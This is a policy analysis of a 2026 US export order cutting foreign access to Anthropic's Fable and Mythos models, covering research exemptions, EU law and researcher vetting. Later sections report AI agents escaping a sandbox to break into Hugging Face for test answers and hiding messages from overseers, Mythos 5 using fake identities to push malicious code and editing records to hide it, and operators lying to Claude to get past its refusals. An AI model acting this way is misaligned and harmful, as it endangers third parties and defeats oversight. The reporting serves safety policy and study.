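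The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

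Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that access to a capability crosses the border while possession of the technology stays in the United States. Export law mostly deals with possession. Treasury sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the government could not simply use that power for an export order because it comes from a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from control.

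### A student, an evaluator's employee and an author

Most of the public argument was about Anthropic and its customers. Researchers' stakes depended on whether they needed access to the model, access to its internals, or only the freedom to publish.

The Indian student in the university group might have been testing Fable's safeguards through the same public interface as any other customer. The published-information rule probably wouldn't have helped, although the Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "plausible out" for Anthropic because Fable was so widely available. The rule does treat information as published if anyone can buy it by subscription, but Fable's subscribers bought only its answers. Anthropic never gave them the model or let them pass on copies of it, so the model itself remained unpublished.

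The fundamental research exclusion wouldn't have restored the student's access either, because the model is an input to the research, not a result of it. The student could not have run new tests, but could have kept analyzing test results from before June 12 with the rest of the group, provided that they planned to publish them and had accepted no restrictions. The student's best legal argument would have been that using a model remotely is not a release, which would have worked equally well for a foreign user who did no research.

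Even a perfect exemption for foreign researchers might not have helped. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it had turned off the model for Americans too, although the order did not cover them. The student would have needed a way to prove eligibility, and Anthropic would have needed a system that could act on the proof.

An Indian engineer at an American evaluation organization who had access to Fable's internal activity or weights would have been in a weaker legal position. Direct access to weights is probably a release, so the advisory opinions on remote software offer less protection. Nobody has published the internals, and the evaluator has probably promised to keep them confidential, so the published-information rule doesn't apply. The research exclusion doesn't cover the internals, for the same reason it doesn't protect the student. If the evaluator has also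 given Anthropic a veto over its report, the exclusion may not cover the results either.

Research institutions already plan for this problem, mostly through paperwork. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* allows research agreements that require the university to identify foreign nationals to a sponsor before they join a project. This helps the sponsor find out who needs a license but doesn't provide one. Under the June order, the engineer needed either Anthropic to obtain a license or the government to make an exception.

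An exemption for approved evaluators and their foreign staff would have been practical almost immediately, because Anthropic could have checked a dozen people at an organization it already worked with. Accommodating the student would have been harder, since Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of millions of customers in an evening.

Researchers with finished results were much better protected. The published-information rule would have let someone who had tested Fable before June 12 post a paper about its weaknesses on a public website during the shutdown. At a university, the research exclusion would also have let the author discuss the draft with foreign colleagues first. The order required a license to export the models, not findings about them, and Lutnick had sent it to Anthropic, not to researchers.

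People did discuss such findings in public. Moussouris published a detailed blog post about the Amazon report on June 15, three days into the shutdown. The Amazon researchers could not have relied on the research exclusion if Amazon meant to keep the report private, but giving it to American officials was not an export and so did not require the exclusion.

Exploit code written by the model is harder to classify. If the government treated dangerous answers as controlled technology, the code would be both something Anthropic released to the researcher and a result of the researcher's experiment. The exclusion would protect it only as a result, and it is unclear from the rules which description would prevail. An author could generally avoid this problem by publishing the code, but not while withholding it for safety.

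The order therefore shows that existing rules leave a serious gap in access. It is weaker evidence that those rules protect publication, because the government didn't try to stop anyone from publishing. When officials wanted to control published software during the encryption dispute, they wrote an exception to the exclusions.

### The partner list and what evaluators lost

The government came closest to giving anyone special status in its June 26 letter, which dropped the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex and for "their foreign national employees." Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

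The government has not published the annex. Accounts of the letter by Semafor, Axios and Mayer Brown name no university or AI safety organization among those listed, though one may be among the hundred or more names. The annex lists American institutions, so the UK AI Security Institute would not belong on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did test Fable's safeguards, but it is part of the department that had issued the order.

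The list returned a useful defensive tool to people who protect power grids and banks, which is a different purpose from safety research. It covered only Mythos, so it didn't help researchers who wanted to know how well the public product's safeguards worked. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Officials were also looking closely at foreign partners, and Semafor reported that they had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

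Still, the letter is a workable model for a research exemption. The government identified organizations it trusted and covered their foreign staff without a separate license for each person. It could do the same for evaluators, perhaps in advance, so that the next emergency order exempts them from the start. The wording would need care, because an exemption for "employees" might leave out a doctoral student on a fellowship, and the university group has two foreign students.

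It is also unclear how much research the shutdown prevented. No evaluator has published a list of tests the shutdown canceled or delayed, and no agency has collected one. Davies's team had reported progress toward a universal jailbreak on June 9, but no public record shows whether the team kept its access after June 12. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research group FAR.AI, complained to Axios that "things feel very ad hoc," but that criticism of the process doesn't show how much work was lost.

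The dates give a rough idea of how much the shutdown could have disrupted research. Outsiders had the public version of Fable for about three days before the shutdown. It then lasted 12 weekdays, which is more than half of the European code's 20 business days and longer than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in total. It would have taken a good part of an evaluator's time in the middle of a study, but very little from one that planned to start in July.

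During the shutdown, the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic and the government, the two parties to the dispute, for evidence about Fable. Evaluators could still study other companies' models. METR found that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks unusually often, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, but a study of another model can't show whether Fable's safeguards hold.

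### The lawsuit, the hearing and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A court might have settled whether remote use is an export. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, used Fable and had employees in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

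Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on either argument. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Researchers face the same threat. An order that lasts a few weeks can end before a court decides whether it was legal, and a small laboratory is less able than a company to pay for a lawsuit.

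On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick questions about the order, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what technical evaluations the department had used, whether outside evaluators had helped prepare them, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 law required for emerging technologies.

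At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters don't need their formal approval. Lutnick had also used a power over emerging technologies, and S&P Global (2026) reported no separate answer about the process for that. Skipping the review made the order faster, but it also meant that no other department had to consider, for example, whether foreign researchers were helping to find the flaws that worried the government.

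Kessler expected more rules on releasing advanced models and pointed to a June executive order that tells agencies to set up a voluntary system for early government access. But he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't use that system. The government withdrew its order on Anthropic's models without giving up its claim to the power to issue it. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country still had no standard process for evaluating the risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedies for them.

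An earlier export regulation was narrower. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models only if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and it did not treat using a model as an export. Under that rule, the student could have kept prompting Fable without a license, and the author could have published. The engineer's position would have depended on whether deeper access counted as receiving the weights.

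The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have stifled American innovation. It never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The remote access covered by the new rule is access to computing power. It requires a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A data center that takes on such customers later needs a license too.

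In that rule, the bureau regulated remote access through the chips, which are physical items it already controlled, so it did not have to claim that using a computer from abroad is itself an export. None of the rule's main provisions covers remote use of an AI model. A foreign researcher who prompts a model still has to rely on the three old advisory opinions, and the June order showed that the department may not follow them.

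## Whether safety research can be told apart from capability research

The Commerce Department would have to define who counts as a safety researcher before it could exempt them from its next emergency order. Developers that offer safety researchers deeper access and legislatures that relax publication rules for them need a definition too. It has to distinguish safety research from *capability research*, which aims to make models better at tasks.

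*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers defining safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper argues that many safety researchers would accept this definition, but in practice they often treat work that meets it as marginal or outside the field. An official who applied the definition would therefore produce a different list of projects from one who asked researchers what counts.

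A project's aim doesn't reliably predict its effects. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, and some safety findings show people how to make models more dangerous.

### Human feedback, interpretability and dangerous tests

Developers often train models on human feedback. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Suppose a company does this to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The raters will mark down dangerous answers, but also broken code and muddled explanations. The chatbot becomes both safer and more useful, and the company can't easily separate the two effects because the feedback doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. As Ren, Basart and colleagues observed in *Safetywashing* (2024), people prefer intelligent assistants, so a model that suits their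 preferences may also be far more capable.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, produces tools that can be used for more than safety. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tried representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty and then strengthen it. This made models somewhat more honest under pressure to lie. Someone with access to a model's weights could build on this safety research to try to weaken the activity that goes with refusing harmful requests, and a developer could build on it to look for activity that goes with careful reasoning and strengthen that.

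Tests of dangerous abilities can also be used to train models in those abilities. Suppose the university group publishes 500 programs with known flaws, along with software that runs each attempted attack and checks whether it worked. The automatic check lets an evaluator measure a model's hacking ability rigorously. It also lets a developer, or a criminal with an open model, train a model to hack by having it attack the programs thousands of times and rewarding each success.

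Researchers have repurposed safety tests before. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was intended to help people study *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. By 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues were using GPQA in *Safety, or Just Capability?* to measure general knowledge and check whether other safety tests measured anything beyond that.

### What the "Safetywashing" study measured

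Ren and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about these overlaps with measurements. They used the word *safetywashing* for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. To find out where this could happen, they checked whether more capable models automatically scored better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models' safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score.

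Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one reverses the other. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
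|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 78.7% (MT-Bench), 62.1% (Chatbot Arena) |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% (ETHICS) |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% (TruthfulQA) |
| Questions for research on scalable oversight | 77.7% (GPQA), 88.8% (QuALITY) |
| Social bias | −37.3% to 33.2% (three benchmarks) |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −42.8% to −28.4% (three kinds of attack) |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% (Sycophancy) |
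| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% (WMDP, three subjects) |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Greater capability alone wouldn't improve scores on the benchmarks for bias, jailbreaks, flattery and weapons knowledge. More capable models did considerably worse on flattery and weapons knowledge.

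Sometimes the result depended on the scoring formula. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a term that becomes very small when the model is highly accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, without becoming better calibrated.

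The study is good evidence that a safety label on a benchmark can mislead, but it doesn't show whether a given research project is safety or capability research. A team might use a benchmark that largely measures capability and still find a technique that makes models safer at the same level of capability. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the argument about interpretability's overlap with capability research rests mostly on examples.

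A benchmark that passed isn't necessarily safe to share, either. Researchers use WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and computer security, to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safer, but someone could reward right answers instead and use the benchmark to train a model in that knowledge. A government that gave lighter publication rules to work with the lowest correlation with capability would favor some of the material that most needs care.

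### What later studies found

Later work supports the finding that some safety properties don't improve with capability. In the MASK test, researchers question a model about a fact both neutrally and in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and they count a lie if the model contradicts its own belief. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency toward harmful behavior, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a popular ranking of general ability.

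Wang and colleagues found a less stable pattern when they ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' general knowledge had a 71% correlation with their average score on safe and unsafe records, but a 16% correlation with their score on safe records alone. The latter correlation had been 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models.

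The choice of models also mattered in another test, which used fictional scenarios to see whether models would blackmail people or leak information. Capability had a correlation of −44% with good behavior across 21 models, but only −16% across 40. The difference could be due to chance, since the samples were small. Even so, an official who relied on the first figure would have been much more confident than the larger sample justified.

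R-Judge's official score would also be a flawed basis for a rule, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings across the field. Benchmarks can help researchers measure progress on safety, but they are too unsettled to be used for deciding who gets a legal privilege.

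### Topic, institution or conduct

A rule could instead depend on the topic of the research, on where the researchers work, or on what they do.

A *topic test* would count a project as safety research if it studies a listed subject, such as jailbreaks, deception or interpretability, or if it aims to reduce harm. This test fits the purpose of a safety exemption most directly, but a single subject can contain very different work. For example, Ren and colleagues examined benchmarks for adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. They found that an older benchmark, ANLI, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while a test with computer-generated jailbreaks had a correlation of −28.4%. The list would also need regular revision, because some safety problems disappear and others appear as models get larger.

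An *institution test* would cover accredited universities, nonprofit evaluators and government institutes. Officials can apply it in minutes, and the Commerce Department used something similar when it listed organizations that could regain access to Mythos. This relies on the assumption that the approved organizations do safety research. An institution test would write into law a habit that Ren and colleagues call "safety by association," in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

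A *conduct test* would be based on how researchers work and what they share. For example, it could require them to report dangerous flaws to someone who can fix them, keep hazardous material secure, and publish the rest of their results. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed works largely this way. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether a project was about safety, but they would have to decide what counts as hazardous and check that researchers had followed the rules.

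Four projects show how the tests differ. The institution test here covers universities, nonprofits and government bodies, and the conduct test uses the three requirements above.

| Project | Topic | Institution | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university group measures a model's hacking ability, reports the flaws it finds, publishes its results and keeps the attack code secure | Passes | Passes | Passes |
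| A company trains its chatbot on human ratings to make it safer, and keeps the data and results secret | Unclear, since the chatbot also becomes more useful | Fails | Fails |
| A university laboratory studies the internals of an open model, uses what it learns to improve the model's mathematics, and publishes everything | Unclear, since the subject is interpretability but the aim is capability | Passes | Passes |
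| A hobbyist finds a jailbreak, reports it to the developer and publishes after 90 days | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The tests agree only on the university group. The institution test favors the mathematics laboratory over the hobbyist, even though the hobbyist did the safety work. The conduct test admits both, so it doesn't separate safety research from capability research.

Whether that matters depends on the privilege. If it is freedom to publish, the laboratory gains nothing, since current export rules already let it publish. If it is access to an unreleased model, the developer would be helping outsiders do ordinary capability research, perhaps for a competitor. A ban on further training would prevent that, but it would also block some legitimate tests. A narrower condition would let evaluators retrain the model for tests, on the developer's servers, and require them to delete the retrained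 version afterward.

The fundamental research exclusion depends mostly on researchers' conduct, specifically whether they plan to publish and what restrictions they accept. Research at accredited universities is presumed to qualify, though officials can still dispute whether a project is the kind of research ordinarily published in the field. But applying the exclusion doesn't require anyone to decide whether interpretability is a safety topic.

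The exclusion would treat most of the four projects the same way the conduct test does. The secret company project fails, the laboratory's published research qualifies, and the hobbyist can at least rely on the published-information rule once the jailbreak is public. The results differ for the attack code, because withholding it helps the university group under the conduct test but not under the exclusion.

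### The European Union's research exemptions

The EU AI Act exempts some research from its rules, but it doesn't distinguish safety research from capability research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development." Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This second exemption mainly protects companies' product development, and it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

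These exemptions matter to researchers who build AI that the Act regulates, including general-purpose models, systems for high-risk uses such as hiring or policing, and prohibited systems such as certain kinds of emotion recognition. Writing a paper about somebody else's model doesn't make a researcher a *provider*, the Act's term for a person or organization that develops a system or model and supplies it. So the university group could publish its findings without taking on a provider's duties.

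The difficulty begins when researchers release a model. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that this can end the exemption, in the following steps:

1. Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service, which means supplying it for its first use to a particular user or for the developer's own use. It doesn't mention placing a model on the market.
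2. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a free model can count.
3. Researchers often post their models on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and major AI conferences encourage them to do so.
4. If such a post counts as placing the model on the market, the research exemptions stop protecting it, and the researchers may have the same duties as a company.

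*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) confirms part of this reading, explaining that the duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places the model on the market by any route, including direct download.

Suppose a safety team trains a general-purpose model to deceive its users, so that other researchers can practice detecting deception, and then posts the weights. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act probably exempts the model while it stays in the team's laboratory, but that exemption becomes doubtful once the team posts the weights. An open-source license would help only partly, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems and lifts only some of the duties on general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks and keeping records throughout the system's life, which few university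 teams have the staff to do. Fines run up to €15 million for breaking some of the rules on high-risk systems and €35 million for prohibited practices.

The best counterargument rests on the phrase "commercial activity". Under EU guidance on product law, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't usually count as commercial, and a professor who posts a model with a paper looks similar. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety and expressly applies to public bodies, so "commercial" must have a broader meaning. Their reading is plausible, but no court has ruled on it, and they concede that research organizations are unlikely to be an enforcement priority.

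The more likely harm is that universities will be too cautious. Wernick and Meding expect university lawyers to advise against releasing models when the law is unclear, even where a release would be legal. They put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%, but they base that estimate on the difficulties the EU's data protection law caused for medical research, not on a measurement of models that researchers have held back.

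The Act also leaves little room to study the systems it prohibits. A laboratory might want to run another company's manipulative AI system to learn how to detect it. But using a prohibited system is itself an offense, and Article 2(6) exempts only systems developed specifically for research. Wernick and Meding think the Act may allow researchers to examine such systems, but not much more.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 2(6) still covers only systems and models put into service solely for research. But the amendments gave researchers more time. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems now take effect in December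 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

The European Commission planned a series of guidelines on the Act for 2026. Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services, reported that stakeholders had asked for more clarity about the research exemptions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* names Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and lists pre-clinical research and product development as the areas of particular concern. Neither source mentions academics who publish models. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have issued guidelines on the two exemptions.

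The EU has also exempted scientific research, but Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Wyber expects that this definition, if adopted, could become a reference point for other EU laws.

### Whether a blurred line can still work

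Supporters of a safety exemption can reply that many useful laws have unclear boundaries. Officials don't need a perfect definition of safety research if they can recognize clear cases and have a sensible procedure for the rest. The fundamental research exclusion has lasted for decades even though nobody can say exactly where fundamental research ends and product development begins.

This reply works fairly well for the four sample projects. Almost everyone would agree that the university group and the hobbyist are doing safety research, even if they disagree about who should get access to what. The mathematics laboratory's project is hard to classify only if the rule lists interpretability as a subject regardless of the research's aim. Only the company's training on human feedback is hard to classify under every definition, and a company needs no special access to a model it trains itself.

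The harder objection is that a project can be both clearly safety research and clearly dangerous. The university group's 500 flawed programs and automatic checker belong to safety research, but someone could use them to train a better attacker. Even a perfect definition of safety research wouldn't solve that problem, so the rule would still need conditions on what the group may share and with whom.

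Europe's experience suggests that an unclear exemption does less harm when researchers can take steps to make sure they qualify for it. An American professor who is unsure about the exclusion can refuse restrictions on a project and publish the results. A European professor who wants to share a general-purpose model with everyone has no similar option, because the model's status may depend on how a court reads "commercial activity," and labeling it for research use only may not settle the matter.

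A developer or agency that gives a dozen evaluators access to an unreleased model can ask about any project that might not be safety research before it starts. But a publication rule has to work for thousands of researchers who will never speak to an official. If the rule depends on whether their work counts as safety research, some will drop papers they are unsure about without telling anyone, and the government won't learn how much research was lost.

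## Whether research status would be abused, and how its holders could be vetted

Even with a clear definition of safety research, a developer wouldn't know whether an applicant is honest or careful. An impostor could claim to be a researcher. A real researcher could get access for a safety project and use it for something else. An honest evaluator could do harm by accident, because a model with its safeguards off sometimes behaves in ways nobody planned. Each of these problems needs a different kind of check.

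### Hackers who said they were testing defenses

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

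Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

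Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it, saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts. It then improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier. Anthropic holds the logs, so the estimate of the AI's share rests on the company's own analysis.

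The case shows that a stated purpose is poor evidence of what a user intends. Real security testers send many of the same requests with the same explanation, and Claude had no way to check whether the explanation was true. An identity check would have required the operators to name a firm, which Anthropic could then have contacted. A state intelligence service can set up a front company or steal an employee's login, but that takes more effort than lying in a prompt.

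The campaign doesn't show that people abuse research status, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the operators applied for it. They lied directly to the model. Stricter vetting of researchers would not have stopped this, nor would it stop the use of false accounts for distillation, which some companies allegedly practice. Vetting keeps the dangerous ability from impostors only if people *without* the status can't get it, which is the idea behind selling one model as both Fable and Mythos.

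### Genuine access used for something else

In April 2026, a small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contractor did evaluation work and the group used that member's credentials. The group used information about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, to guess the model's location.

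A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

If these reports are right, an identity check wouldn't have helped, because the login belonged to a real employee of a contractor. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so companies that Anthropic had approved, which made a leak nearly inevitable. One careless employee can compromise an organization's access, so Anthropic's later limits on the number of users in the higher tiers of its Cyber Verification Program reduce the risk.

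An earlier leak was harder to reverse. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with weak protection. Whether the leak was careless or deliberate, Meta couldn't take the weights back, whereas Anthropic could at least close an account on a model it hosted.

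The closest export-control case to an abuse of research status is the conviction of J. Reece Roth, but he broke the terms of a military contract and wasn't using a research exemption as cover.

None of these cases clearly shows a safety researcher obtaining special access and then using it for a hidden purpose. This is only weak evidence that such abuse is rare because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, companies disclose few incidents involving advanced models, and no comprehensive system exists for reporting misuse publicly. A developer that removed a dishonest evaluator might never tell anyone.

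### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The accidents are much better documented publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and put the AI agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could install software through an internal package server.

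The agents found flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. They used flaws in the company's systems and credentials that its users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

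OpenAI had missed several warnings:

- In May, agents began leaving messages for each other on the package server. An internal team saw some of this, as well as forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 4, the agents' activity knocked the package server offline. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

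Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

The sandbox failed because it relied heavily on a shared server that agents could reach and attack. OpenAI's slow response was at least as serious a failure. The company couldn't have known about every flaw in the server, but its staff had already seen agents getting around the controls.

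OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped using ExploitGym. It now bars high-risk tests from direct internet access and runs the models' code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

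OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to review the agents' behavior independently.

### Mythos 5 targets real people in a British test

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Four days later, agents began attacking outsiders during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given them internet access. As in OpenAI's test, the evaluators had disabled the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

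AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

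AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped everything within an hour.

AISI had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, which means they hadn't escaped from a sandbox. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider this access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed for watching the test as it ran. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its intended limits. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

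AISI now requires a reason for each decision to grant internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that the agents can solve each task as intended. It is also checking its old tests for similar behavior.

### Three break-ins from an outside evaluator's systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were working in, or connecting to, a test environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities.

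Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and nobody had checked.

| Model | What happened | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the company was real, but continued |
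| Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour | Considered that the internet might be real, then wrongly decided it was simulated |
| An unreleased research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day it began the review. It promised to monitor test records more closely and do more checks on the companies that run tests for it.

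These incidents are the most relevant to special access because they involved an outside evaluator. But Anthropic wrote the incorrect instructions and could have tested the connection, so the incidents don't show that outsiders are more careless than a developer's own staff. OpenAI's accident, which involved no outside evaluator, did more damage to its victim's systems.

### Human mistakes and model behavior

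Some news reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue." *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) rejects that description because it shifts blame away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Woodward and Rogoyski regard containment as a discipline that any organization can practice. The British case and the one involving Irregular support this view, since internet access was open in both.

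But the models' behavior also mattered. After the British incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

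An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to stay within the limits of a test. Anyone who wants to run a powerful model without safeguards should have to show how they will contain it, whether they work for a developer, a government or a university.

### How the EU vets researchers who study online platforms

The European Union already has a legal procedure for giving outsiders access to companies' private information. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets *vetted researchers* obtain data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't give access to AI models, but a law on model access could copy the procedure:

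1. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They can apply in the country where the platform has its EU base or through the regulator in their research organization's own country, which makes an initial assessment.
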